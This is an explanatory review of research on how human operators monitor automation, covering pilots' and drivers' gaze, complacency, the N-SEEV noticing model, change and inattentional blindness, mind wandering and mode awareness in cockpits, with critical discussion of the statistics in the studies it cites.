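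People often explain complacency as too much trust. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, participants who trusted the automation more left longer gaps between looks (a correlation of 0.34) and detected fewer failures (−0.39). Both relationships are modest, and the correlations appear to have been calculated as if repeated measurements of the same 24 people were independent. The constant-high group did not report significantly more trust than the others, but with six people in each group, the comparison had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. Its members were the least confident in their own monitoring, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They knew the automation sometimes failed and may have suspected they were missing something.

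A heavier workload can make people look at an automated system's display less without making them trust the system more. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) reviews two experiments that found opposite relationships between trust and monitoring. In one, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people did a tracking task while a 70 percent reliable signalling system helped them watch for engine faults. When tracking became harder, they looked less at the engine display and trusted the system less. In the other, by Bailey and Scerbo, people monitored several displays with automation that was either 87 percent reliable or at least 98 percent reliable. They trusted the more reliable automation more but monitored it less well.

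Sato explains the first result by suggesting that people who rarely look at a system get a poor idea of what it does. Researchers commonly distinguish between trust in how well automation performs, how it works, and the purpose behind it. Harder tracking reduced the first two kinds of trust, which depend on watching the system in action. Trust and looking therefore affect each other, and a supervisor who seldom checks a system may be too busy to have formed much of an opinion about it.

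The harder tracking task might also have seemed more important. Sato thought that Wickens and his colleagues might have found little effect of priority because their spoken instructions were too weak. In Sato's experiment, participants could compare their tracking with a baseline, and Sato instructed them either to put tracking first or to do as well as possible on all three tasks. They reported lower trust in the automation's performance when all tasks had equal priority. Sato concluded that priority changes how load affects trust.

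The kind of competing task matters too. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, reanalysed the eye movements of 39 students who did tracking, engine monitoring and a radio task for two 20-minute periods. They measured how evenly people spread their looks using entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of looking at area i. Entropy is zero when the eyes never leave one area and highest when all areas get equal shares. It fell from 0.72 to 0.58 when tracking became harder, and people were less likely to move their eyes away from the tracking task. The order in which they looked at the three tasks also became more predictable. Frequent radio messages had the opposite effect. People who received 16 messages spread their looks more widely than people who received four. A task that needs continuous control thus holds the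 eyes in place, whereas a task made of separate interruptions keeps moving them around. The wider scanning did not necessarily benefit the automation, since Cui and colleagues think that many of the extra looks went to the radio display in anticipation of the next message.

The narrower scanning in this experiment should not be called complacent, because the signalling system never missed a fault. It gave 28 correct warnings and 12 false alarms in each period. A student who ignored the gauges until the red light came on would still have had a chance to deal with every malfunction, and needed to look mainly to check whether a warning was genuine. Looking less is more dangerous when automation can fail without warning, as in the 1993 task.

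### Gaze in manual and automated driving

Driving allows a direct comparison because the same person can drive manually and then hand control to the car. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) had 34 people drive a simulator with a real Peugeot 308 body facing a 180-degree screen. The simulated car could drive itself under some conditions and prompted the driver to take over under others. A tablet showed the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, and how well the car could detect its surroundings. Drivers had no films to watch or messages to answer, and the researchers expected them to pay attention to the drive.

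| Where drivers looked | Viewing time in automated mode, relative to manual mode |
|---|---|
| Road and surroundings | 1.1 times (not a significant difference) |
| Speedometer | 0.3 times |
| Tablet | 1.6 times |
| Central mirror | 1.6 times |

Cai and colleagues at one point describe the speedometer result the other way round, but their comparisons of viewing time and number of fixations both show a fall to about a third. Automation changed where drivers looked but did not reduce looking in general. Drivers checked their speed less when they no longer controlled it, and looked more at the tablet, which showed information about the automation. At handovers and takeovers, the tablet's share rose to eight or nine times its level in manual driving.

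Other drivers have looked away from the road much more. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and others in which drivers directed 75 percent of their gaze at the road in manual driving and 41 percent in automated driving. These drivers had something else to do while the car drove. The two studies also differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the 1993 result, in which people supervised automation well until they had competing tasks.

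Neither study shows how much looking would have been enough. A car that can safely wait for its driver to respond to a request needs less supervision than one that can fail without warning. Checking the speedometer less makes sense while the car controls its speed properly, but if that control fails, an unexpected speed may be the first sign. The crew of flight 1951 faced the same difficulty with their airspeed.

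### Are some people more prone to complacency?

Cai and colleagues report that differences between drivers accounted for only 1.8 percent of the variance in viewing time. This figure does not show that all drivers monitor alike. Most of the variance came from differences between areas, since any driver looks at the road far more than at the mirror. The model also had only one overall level for each driver across all four areas. A driver who looks more at the tablet has to look less at something else, so a real difference in where drivers look would hardly change that level.

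Psychologists have more often studied individual differences with questionnaires. A scale from 1993 includes an item about whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues argue that the scale mostly measures trust in particular technologies, some of them now obsolete. They wrote ten new items about automation and workload and gave them to 475 people online. The items formed two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and the other about the need to monitor it. The respondents also read scenarios in which they were busy while an automated system was running, and said how often they would check it.

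Only the monitoring items predicted the answers, correlating at −0.42 with complacency in the scenarios. They predicted complacency better than the old scale or general trust in machines did, which suggests that a person can think highly of automation and still believe in checking it. But a correlation of that size leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. Both measurements also came from the same survey, and people who say that monitoring matters will naturally say that they would do it. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale against eye movements, which would show whether it predicts what people do when a second task needs their hands.

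### Reasonable and mistaken reductions in checking

People should check a more reliable system less often, so evidence that they do does not show a fault in their monitoring. The constant-high group's early behaviour is the best sign in these experiments that checking fell too far. Outside the laboratory, errors probably usually come from the supervisor's estimate of the failure rate, f, because the frequency of rare failures is hard to judge from experience.

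Suppose a supervisor has seen no failures in 1,000 minutes. If failures arrive at random, they could still average one every 333 minutes, because at that rate 5 percent of 1,000-minute periods would have no failures. A cautious supervisor who plans for that rate, with the costs used earlier, should look about every 3.7 minutes. Looking only every 20 minutes would, by the same standard, require 500 hours without a failure. People often relax on much less evidence. Aerossurance describes a railway team that had a near miss with a train near Doncaster in 2015. The team had earlier walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running, and so assumed they could do it again after lunch.

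A record with no observed failures is also weaker evidence of reliability if nobody was monitoring. Participants in the gauge task were not told about the failures they missed, so to a person who caught half of them, the automation would have seemed to fail half as often as it did. By the square-root formula, that person would then wait about 1.4 times as long between looks and, in a task where failures soon disappear, would miss still more of them. This error can reinforce itself even when the supervisor reasons sensibly from what they have seen, which is one reason trainers deliberately expose operators to failures.

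An average failure rate can mislead as well, because automation that is reliable in most conditions may be unreliable, or not working at all, in the present one. Sato recounts the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot believed the autothrottle would manage the airspeed during the landing, but it had stopped doing so. Autothrottles had worked well for years, but that record did not apply to a mode in which the system was not holding the speed. The pilot needed a correct mental model of the system to know when to check more often.

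Some supervisors may know the risk and accept it. Gemma Innes-Jones, a researcher whose work Aerossurance discusses, proposes replacing the word "complacency" with two questions: whether the person perceived the risk and whether they tolerated it. In the model, a person who fails to perceive a risk has a wrong value for f or L. Someone who tolerates the risk may have the right values but give the losses less weight than their employer or passengers would, so telling that person how often the system fails will not change how often they look.

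The harm from discovering a failure late can also change faster than a supervisor's checking habits. If an unnoticed failure is 100 times as harmful during an approach as in cruise, the best interval between checks is a tenth as long, even though the automation is equally reliable. A pilot who checks every two minutes in cruise should then check every 12 seconds on the approach, which is also when the pilot is busiest with the checklist, the radio and the landing flaps.

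## When an unexpected signal is noticed and when it is missed

Between checks, a supervisor depends on the display to show that something has changed. On many Boeing flight decks, a green box appears around a mode annunciation when the mode changes and disappears about ten seconds later. The pilot is usually looking elsewhere for a current task when the box appears, so it works only if it draws the pilot's eyes away from that task. Pilots often miss signals like this. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 flight-simulator studies and found that pilots missed about a third of unexpected events, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light on the instrument panel.

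### How a change reaches the eyes

A pilot can miss a change because peripheral vision doesn't register it, or because the next eye movement goes to something else the pilot wants to look at.

In a 1997 demonstration, Ronald Rensink and colleagues repeatedly alternated two versions of a photograph that differed in one detail. When one version directly replaced the other, the detail flickered and people found it almost at once. With a brief blank screen between the versions, the whole picture flickered, and people could search for many seconds without finding even a large difference. Psychologists call this failure change blindness. Pilots can miss changes in a similar way without a blank screen. Their eyes move two or three times a second and see poorly while moving, so a change during an eye movement has no visible onset. Blinks and other changes nearby can also hide an onset.

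Change blindness can also occur when a person looks directly at a change. *Supporting dynamic change detection*, which concerns people monitoring a radar display, distinguishes changes that people never look at from changes they look at but fail to register. When a signal appears in peripheral vision, the second kind of failure can occur only if the person first looks at the signal.

Peripheral vision is poor at picking up both colour and detail. *Moticons*, a study of moving icons, describes people as almost colour-blind at the edge of the visual field and cites a 1972 experiment in which static targets far from the point of gaze were virtually invisible, while moving ones were easy to detect. Peripheral vision can pick up the green box as it appears. A moment later the box is a motionless coloured outline, and a pilot who didn't see it appear will probably find it only by looking there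 for some other reason.

### Why busy displays weaken a signal

*The Effect of Ratio of Changing to Static Stimuli on the Attentional* reports two experiments on how attention responds when several items change at once. A new item attracted less attention when other items appeared at the same time. When enough items appeared together, attention went to the position where nothing had appeared. Likewise, when enough items disappeared together, attention went to the one that remained. A new item therefore seems to attract attention largely because it differs from what is happening in the rest of the display.

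Hancock and Phillips found a similar effect with colour in *Pop-out from abrupt visual onsets*. They added several new items to a background of similar ones and asked people to pick out the odd one. When all the new items appeared together, people had trouble finding even one red item among several green ones. Separating the odd item from the others by about 40 milliseconds restored performance. A colour that is obvious in a static display can therefore be hard to find if it appears at the same time as several other changes, as may happen when an aircraft changes several modes at once.

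Researchers disagree about why a conspicuous item sometimes fails to capture attention. Jan Theeuwes has argued that a difficult search narrows the area over which people spread their attention, leaving the item outside it. Lien and Ruthruff (2023), in *Shattering the Attentional Window*, object that odd colours fail to capture attention even in easy searches, while items that appear suddenly can capture it in difficult ones. They think capture depends on what people are searching for, as the signal suppression hypothesis also implies. If they are right, a signal that appears suddenly may still capture a busy pilot's attention, but a change of colour alone is a poor way to interrupt someone looking for something specific.

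In a 2004 study, Mark Nikolic, James Orr and Nadine Sarter tested the green box in a simplified laboratory task. While doing another task, participants had to notice boxes like those that mark mode changes. They missed more boxes, and responded more slowly to those they noticed, when the box was farther from the centre of the display, when the items around it were similar in colour, and when those items moved. Participants knew that boxes would appear, so the misses and delays came from the display rather than from surprise.

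Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2011), in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, later reproduced these effects with a computer model. They point out that technical standards for warnings concentrate on salience, although the task and the rest of the display also determine whether people notice a warning. A designer who looks straight at a warning on an otherwise quiet screen is testing it under the most favourable conditions.

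### N-SEEV step by step

The N-SEEV model (the N stands for "noticing") adds a sudden event to the SEEV simulation of scanning. The model predicts how attention divides among displays, how likely the eyes are to move from one display to another, and how many eye movements it takes to reach a new signal (Steelman, McCarley and colleagues, 2009, *N-SEEV*).

*Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2010) describes a version of SEEV with 15 areas of interest in and around a cockpit. The model first moves a simulated eye among these areas, with one fixation every half second. Then an event appears. The analyst supplies pictures of the cockpit before and after the change, and the program calculates salience from the difference between them. The analyst can give certain colours, such as red and amber, extra weight.

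The event is less likely to attract the eye the farther it is from the current fixation. One parameter, the field of view, controls how steeply this effect weakens with distance, and the analyst can narrow the field to represent a pilot under stress or heavy mental load. The event's location also has a value and an expectancy. Expectancy ranges from 0, for an event the pilot has no reason to anticipate, to 1. The program combines these influences into a score for the location and includes it with the scores of the other areas in SEEV's usual weighted draw for the next fixation. If the eye lands somewhere else, the program recalculates the scores using the new distance from the event.

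A run ends when the eye reaches the event. Because the result depends on where the eye was when the event appeared, the program repeats each run 1,000 times to get a distribution of noticing times. It counts the event as missed if the eye does not reach it within 15 fixations, or 7.5 seconds.

A simplified calculation shows how this rule works. If the eye had the same chance p of landing on the event at every fixation, the chance of a miss would be

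(1 − p)¹⁵.

The pilot misses the event 46 percent of the time when p is 5 percent, 21 percent of the time when p is 10 percent, and less than 4 percent of the time when p is 20 percent. A modest increase in a weak signal's ability to attract attention therefore makes the pilot much less likely to miss it.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much an event's pull on the eye helps it get noticed. In one of Gore and colleagues' simulations, the eye spent 3 percent of its time at the location of a completely unexpected event. If each fixation had a 3 percent chance of landing there, 63 percent of events would still be unseen after 15 fixations. The simulated miss rate was 39 percent, and the event's pull on the eye probably accounts for much of the difference.

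Wickens and colleagues chose the cutoff of 7.5 seconds because it gave the best fit to the data, and it has little independent justification. If a warning light stays on, a pilot may notice it after nine seconds and still have time to act. A brief signal such as the green box does need some cutoff, but it should depend on how long the signal lasts.

*NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) reports that the N-SEEV model's predictions correlated at 0.85 with where pilots looked in a Boeing 747 simulator, and at more than 0.95 with noticing times and accuracy in the green-box experiment. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers ran the model repeatedly on the green-box results to find the scanning speed and cutoff that matched them best. The correlation shows that N-SEEV can reproduce the effects of clutter, distance and movement, but new data would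 be a harder test.

### What pilots missed in 25 studies

Wickens and colleagues looked for that test in earlier simulator studies. They found 34 that presented pilots with an unexpected event and could classify the conditions in 25 of them. For each condition, they totaled the events missed and presented across the relevant studies, so larger studies counted for more.

They also distinguished the first surprise in an experiment, which they called a black swan, from later ones, which they called grey swans. A pilot who has experienced one failure in the simulator knows another may follow. Some studies included a head-up display, which projects flight information onto a transparent panel in the pilot's forward view. Others included a highway-in-the-sky display, which draws the planned route on a cockpit screen as a tunnel for the pilot to fly through.

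| Condition | Events missed |
|---|---|
| During departure (one study of eight pilots) | 50% |
| During cruise | 47% |
| During approach | 39% |
| While taxiing | 20% |
| First surprise, outside the window | 50% |
| Later surprise, outside the window | 23% |
| First surprise, inside the cockpit | 41% |
| Later surprise, inside the cockpit | 41% |
| First surprise outside, with highway-in-the-sky display | 55% |
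| First surprise outside, without it | 33% |
| Any event outside, with head-up display | 36% |
| Any event outside, without it | 27% |

Pilots missed the first surprise outside the window more than twice as often as later ones. Some of this difference is probably due to the highway-in-the-sky display, which many of the first-surprise studies used and which draws pilots' eyes down into the cockpit. Without that display, pilots missed 33 percent of first surprises, only ten percentage points more than the figure for later ones. This comparison is also imperfect because the studies differed in other ways, but it suggests that the raw figures overstate the effect of surprise.

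Inside the cockpit, surprise made no difference to whether pilots noticed a signal. Wickens and colleagues had not expected this and suspected that other differences between the studies had cancelled the effect. The result does not establish that expectation is unimportant for cockpit instruments, because it comes from comparing different groups of studies rather than pilots in one controlled experiment.

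A head-up display lets pilots read information while keeping their eyes on the outside world, yet pilots who used one missed more of what happened outside. Fischer, Haines and Price had reported the same problem in 1980 with an unexpected aircraft on the runway. Gore and colleagues think the display's symbols clutter the view and hide events. The N-SEEV model cannot easily represent this, so they left head-up displays out of their test of it.

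These miss rates may not carry over to airline operations. Many of the studies used a single pilot, and a second pilot would probably catch some of the missed events. Gore and colleagues also cite evidence that pilots in real flight detected other aircraft earlier than pilots in simulators did. However, the analysis included only events with a clear beginning, so it leaves out slow changes such as the loss of airspeed on flight 1951, which are even harder to notice with peripheral vision.

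### How well N-SEEV predicted the misses

Wickens and colleagues set the event's expectancy to 0 to simulate a first surprise and to 0.2 to simulate a later one. They represented the highway-in-the-sky display by raising the value and bandwidth of the attitude indicator, where the tunnel would appear. This cut the simulated pilot's time looking outside from 20 percent to 10 percent.

| Condition | Predicted misses | Observed misses |
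|---|---|---|
| First surprise, outside | 39% | 50% |
| Later surprise, outside | 29% | 23% |
| Later surprise, inside the cockpit | 48% | 41% |
| First surprise outside, with highway-in-the-sky display | 41% | 55% |
| First surprise outside, without it | 28% | 33% |

All of the model's predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed values, and it got the direction of all three effects right. Events were harder to notice when they were wholly unexpected, when they were inside the cockpit, and when the pilot had a highway-in-the-sky display.

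Wickens and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between predicted and observed miss rates across six points. But they counted the later surprise outside the window twice, because it is in both the expectancy and location comparisons. Counting each condition once lowers the correlation to 0.67. Neither correlation would be statistically significant by the usual standard with so few points.

The researchers also had some freedom to improve the fit. They tried cutoffs of 15 and 20 fixations and expectancies of 0.1 and 0.2 for later surprises, and in each case kept the value that matched the data better. Choosing where in the cockpit to place the event gave them even more freedom. In Gore and colleagues' simulations, the predicted miss rate for a dull change was 22 percent beside the attitude indicator, 48 percent just above the flight computer's control unit, and 57 percent between that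 unit and the screen for text messages. The observed rate of 41 percent pools events from many positions, so the model's prediction could have been close to it or far from it, depending on where the analyst placed the event.

N-SEEV is therefore more trustworthy for comparing two designs than for estimating how many signals pilots will miss. Gore and colleagues used it for both. For future procedures in which pilots would be responsible for keeping their distance from other aircraft, it predicted that they would miss 50 percent of unexpected outside events in light traffic. Heavy traffic, cloud and an engine failure raised this to 64 percent. Halving the field of view, to represent the mental load of diagnosing the failure, raised it to 83 percent. No pilot data were available to check these predictions, and the last increase comes entirely from an assumption about how far mental load narrows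 the view.

The same simulations show why response times can be a misleading measure of a warning. When the pilot missed 64 percent of events, the average time to notice the others was 3.0 seconds. When misses rose to 83 percent, the average fell to 2.5 seconds, because the pilot now noticed only events close to the point of gaze, which the eye reached quickly. An evaluation based only on response times would have favoured the worse condition.

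### How rarity affects detection

People respond more slowly to improbable signals. According to the Hick–Hyman law, response time is about

a + b log₂(1/p),

where p is the signal's probability and a and b are constants. Each halving of the probability adds the same delay. The law describes signals that people do eventually respond to, however, and Wickens and colleagues were more concerned that people may never notice a truly unexpected event.

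Visual search experiments show that people can miss a target because it is rare, even when finding it is their only task. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered, semi-transparent images, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. They stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

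Part of this effect is what a sensible observer would do. Suppose an image gives the observer some amount of evidence that a tool is present. The evidence varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, and a real tool raises it by 3 on average. An observer who considers a miss exactly as bad as a false alarm should report a tool when the evidence exceeds

1.5 + ln((1 − p)/p) / 3,

where p is the share of images with a tool. Rarer tools call for stronger evidence, so the observer will miss more of them.

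| Images with a tool | Misses in the 2005 experiment | Misses by the ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% |

The value of 3 is an illustration that happens to match the first row, so the other rows are only a rough guide. They do show that misses can rise without people becoming careless. Most supervisors, however, should not treat the two errors as equal. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an observer who expects a target in one case out of a hundred should demand no more evidence than one who expects a target half the time and treats the errors as equally bad. The 30 percent miss rate would then be a real failure, since that judgment, like a judgment of complacency, depends on how bad each error is.

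In *Great expectations*, Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2013) studied rarity in a task closer to supervisory work. People tracked a target by hand while monitoring displays at the side for alerts. The alerts appeared more often in some places than others, and varied in salience and distance from the centre. In the unlikely places, people missed more alerts and took longer to detect the rest. Clutter and distance also impaired detection more there. People could still notice a distant or crowded alert in a likely place because they were already inclined to look there.

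Even this experiment probably understates the effect of a real surprise, because its participants knew that alerts would come and had seen them before. An airline pilot may never meet a particular failure in an entire career. Wickens and colleagues suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from an infrequent one, which would help explain why their model, N-SEEV, underestimated the effect of surprise. In N-SEEV, a drop in expectancy from 0.2 to 0 has the same effect as any other drop of that size.

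### Can salience make up for low expectancy?

If clutter and distance do the most harm when people do not expect a signal, as the 2013 experiment suggests, a design that reduces both should help most with unexpected signals. *Symbol Salience Augments Change-Detection Performance in Cockpit Weather Displays* (Ahlstrom and Racine, 2019) also found that more salient symbols helped people detect changes.

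But "salience" covers several properties that are not equally useful. N-SEEV predicts that pilots would miss 22 percent of dull changes beside the attitude indicator. Making the change amber lowers this only to 18 percent, and making it red does not lower it further. If the change is a light going out at the same place, predicted misses rise to 60 percent. By contrast, moving the dull change from the far side of the cockpit to the attitude indicator cuts predicted misses from 57 to 22 percent. An amber or red light might help more in a remote position, where there are more misses to prevent, but Gore and colleagues did not simulate that. Steelman-Allen (2011) drew a similar conclusion from her experiments. In *Modeling the control of visual attention in complex workspaces*, she recommends placing critical alerts that people rarely expect close to the central display and away from anything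 else that moves.

Stronger movement can make a distant signal noticeable, but it can also disrupt other work. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared five ways of marking an aircraft on a large radar screen while people did another task. Colour was less effective than movement, even when the colour was animated, and some notifications went unnoticed. People missed none when a pulsating box or concentric circles surrounded the aircraft, or when the background changed in opacity, but the circles and the changing background were intrusive and interfered with the main task. A control room could not use signals that strong for every mode change, because they would compete with one another for attention.

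The evidence supports using salience to make up for low expectancy when a signal is rare, urgent and close to where people already look, or when it moves strongly enough to justify an interruption. It is much weaker for relying on a small coloured box at the edge of a busy display. None of these experiments has shown that salience fully compensates for surprise, because people in a study of alerts generally know that alerts are coming.

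On flight 1951, the amber box around the airspeed flashed for longer than N-SEEV's cutoff, but the crew did not act. They responded when the control columns shook, which they could feel wherever they were looking.

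## Looking without noticing, understanding or acting

In N-SEEV, the pilot notices a signal as soon as the simulated eye lands on it. A real operator can look straight at a signal without registering it, register it without understanding it, or understand it and still do nothing. These failures can leave the same eye-movement record, so researchers need other evidence to distinguish them.

### Inattentional blindness

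In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to follow part of the action in a video. Almost half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something visible, even when looking directly at it, because attention is on something else. Mumaw and Billman give the example of Spanair flight 5022, which crashed after its crew checked the flaps before take-off and did not see that the setting was wrong.

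In *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, Dill and Young looked for the same failure in a NASA simulator. Ten airline crews flew more than 230 approaches, and on 28 of them another aircraft converged on their path. The navigation display showed the intruder, but on 13 flights neither pilot mentioned it while the conflict developed. On seven of those flights the crew dealt with it only at around 450 feet or lower, and on the other six they never mentioned it. Yet in the 30 seconds after a conflict began, at least one pilot was looking at the navigation display about 27 percent of the time, in looks averaging 3.5 to 4 seconds.

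This is weaker evidence of inattentional blindness than it seems. The area of interest was the whole navigation display, so a pilot could have spent that time looking at the aircraft ahead and never looked at the intruder. Detection also depended heavily on the scenario. Crews noticed the intruder on nine of ten flights when it converged early, but on only one of seven when an aircraft on the parallel approach abandoned its landing and turned across their path. Dill and Young suggest that some pilots may have taken the intruder for a normal part of the simulation. A pilot who saw it but said nothing for that reason would be counted as inattentionally blind.

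People whose attention is fixed on one thing can also miss what they hear. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, describes a simulated go-around in which the flying pilot, busy entering an altitude and heading, did not notice that the aircraft had climbed past its target of 2,500 feet, even when his colleague told him they were passing 3,000. Mumaw and Billman describe accidents in which a disoriented pilot kept pushing the nose down while a warning system called out "terrain, terrain", sometimes for as long as ten seconds.

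### Mind wandering

Attention can also leave the task altogether. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) had 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots act as monitoring pilot on simulated flight segments of about 16 minutes. The pilots had to make a standard callout as the aircraft descended to each assigned altitude, a routine duty on every airline flight. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

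The 16 pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and said they were thinking about something else 36 percent of the time. Only one pilot made every callout, which is about what would be expected if all 16 had the same 25 percent chance of missing each of nine callouts. A few careless pilots therefore probably don't account for the misses.

Other duties most clearly reduced callouts. Pilots who were talking or operating equipment when a callout was due made 42 percent of their callouts, compared with 82 percent for those who were only monitoring. The effect of mind wandering depended on the phase of flight. During arrivals, when there was nearly always another altitude to watch for, pilots whose minds were wandering when they were next questioned had made 68 percent of their callouts, compared with 91 percent for those thinking about the flight. The pattern reversed during approaches,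 when pilots whose minds were wandering had made 92 percent and those thinking about the flight had made 70 percent.

Casner and Schooler attribute the reversal to the gaps between a controller's instructions on an approach. Pilots had 84 percent of their off-task thoughts in those gaps, when they had no altitude to call out, which suggests they had some control over when their minds wandered. But the 92 percent figure comes from only 13 callouts.

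Responsibility for the flight seems to matter too. At the highest level of automation, the flying pilot and the monitoring pilot both mainly watched the automation, and they spent similar amounts of time on other duties. Yet the same pilots reported off-task thoughts 21 percent of the time as the flying pilot and 41 percent as the monitoring pilot. The researchers did not track eye movements, so the study cannot show how often a pilot missed a callout while looking at the altimeter.

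### Vigilance and disengagement

When people watch for rare events in a laboratory, they usually detect fewer of them as time passes. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement, and most of it appears within the first 15 minutes. Some think this happens because sustained attention is hard work and drains mental resources faster than people can restore them. Others think people learn how seldom anything happens and turn their thoughts to something more rewarding.

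Casner and Schooler found no such decline in their pilots, perhaps because other duties kept interrupting their monitoring. The study had only about 47 callouts at each stage of the segments, too few to rule out a small decline. Mind wandering did not increase over time either. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots already know how rarely the flight will need their attention, so they can start daydreaming at once.

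Complacency may contribute to mind wandering. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) propose that people who rely too readily on automation turn the attention this frees to unrelated thoughts. Gouraud and colleagues accept that mind wandering could also make people more complacent.

Losing interest in a task and becoming drowsy may both slow an operator's responses, but they could affect eye movements differently. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 volunteers supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Four readings drifted slightly but constantly. Occasionally the autopilot made a larger change, and the participant had to judge whether it followed a rule. These larger changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. The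 researchers assumed that long waits would cause disengagement and that vigilance would fall over the session. They measured eye movements in the four seconds before each larger change, when no sudden event drew the eyes.

| Measure | After a longer wait | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Eye jumps | Fewer | No clear change |
| Fixations | Fewer and longer | Same number, but shorter |
| Blinks | Slightly fewer | More, and longer |
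| Eyelids | No clear change | Slightly narrower |
| Response time | Slower | No slower |

The two patterns differ, although the eyelid narrowing became uncertain when the analysis allowed for differences in how individuals changed over time. Participants also showed signs of lower vigilance without any measured loss of performance. That may be partly because Ficarella and colleagues excluded the roughly 10 percent of changes that drew no response, including any that participants missed completely.

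The researchers then tried to predict from the eye movements whether each response would be fast or slow. At best, they were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The result supports treating disengagement and reduced vigilance as separate problems, but an alarm based on these predictions would be wrong nearly as often as right.

### The 747-400 study

An attentive operator still has to know what a display implies. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens examined this problem in a study of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes how ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter acting as the other pilot. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements and tested their knowledge of the automation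 afterwards.

The researchers planted a series of problems in the flight. A runway change deleted the take-off speeds from the flight computer, for example, and a controller's instructions took the aircraft off its programmed route. Three times, the researchers changed a mode annunciation to one that was wrong for that part of the flight, without changing what the aircraft did.

The pilots looked mostly at what the aircraft was doing and much less at what the automation was set to do. According to Sarter, they spent 31 percent of their time on the primary flight display and 25 percent on the navigation display, but only 2.5 percent on the mode annunciations. A look at the annunciations lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the primary flight display. These figures imply that the pilots looked at the annunciations about every 16 seconds, for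 a total of 90 seconds an hour.

Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at each of the three false annunciations. In these cases, at least 30 in total, the displayed mode made no sense, but a pilot noticed that something was wrong only once. The researchers had to infer whether pilots noticed from what they said and did. Since the aircraft kept flying correctly, a pilot might have found the text odd and decided that it did not matter.

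Another planted problem did have consequences. During the cruise, a controller assigned the aircraft a new altitude. When the pilot entered it, the automation switched to "VNAV ALT", a mode that keeps the aircraft level when it reaches the planned start of the descent. To descend on time, the pilot had to take an extra step to restore "VNAV PTH".

Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the correct mode before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine looked at "VNAV ALT" but did nothing, and seven apparently never looked. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. A trainer who checked only whether pilots had looked at the mode would have passed the nine who looked but did not act.

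### Poor display or missing knowledge?

The researchers concluded that gaps in the pilots' knowledge and the automation's low observability both contributed to problems like this. Observability is how well an interface lets the operator see what the automation is doing and will do next.

In cruise, the aircraft flies level in either mode, so the altitude and speed looked normal until the descent point. The main visible difference was the last three letters of the mode's name, and a pilot needs a mental model of the system to work out from those letters that the aircraft will miss its descent. Mumaw wrote in 2000 that pilots understood the automation of the vertical path especially poorly. Their training covered how to operate the automation but didn't adequately explain why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode.

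The eye-movement results do not show how much each cause contributed. Mumaw and Billman say that the nine pilots may have been unaware of which mode was active, or may have known the mode but not understood its effect. Asking a pilot what "VNAV ALT" does at the descent point can help separate these explanations. A wrong answer would indicate a gap in knowledge. A pilot who answers correctly but left the mode engaged in flight probably did not notice the letters, or did not think through their meaning at the time.

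There is some evidence that pilots often don't take in the letters. Sarter describes a 2001 experiment by Diez and colleagues, who interrupted five pilots during simulated flights and asked them to recall what their instruments showed. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and position well, but they could often say only that some mode was engaged, not which one. They tended to fixate 200 to 300 milliseconds longer on the items they recalled correctly. This fits the short looks in the 747-400 study, though five people are too few to establish how long a pilot needs to look.

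Looking mainly at altitude and speed is reasonable, since those readings show directly whether the aircraft is flying safely. The habit fails when the automation is behaving correctly but will later do the wrong thing, as happened in "VNAV ALT" mode.

### How many mode changes do pilots check?

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) measured how often pilots look at a mode annunciation after it changes. Twelve professional pilots flew a one-hour simulated trip from Amsterdam to London with Boeing 737 displays. The pilots caused 247 of the 418 mode changes, and the automation caused the other 171. According to Sarter, pilots looked at the new mode within 10 seconds in 47 percent of cases, took between 10 and 20 seconds in another 13 percent, and never checked it in the remaining 40 percent. Whether the pilot or the automation had caused the change made no significant difference.

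The 40 percent is close to the average share of changes that each pilot missed, since the monitoring pilots checked 65 percent and the flying pilots checked 56 percent. It cannot be the share that both missed, which could be at most 35 percent. Both would have missed about 15 percent if each pilot's checks were independent of the other's, and more if they tended to check the same changes, as Jarvis's parallel monitoring suggests.

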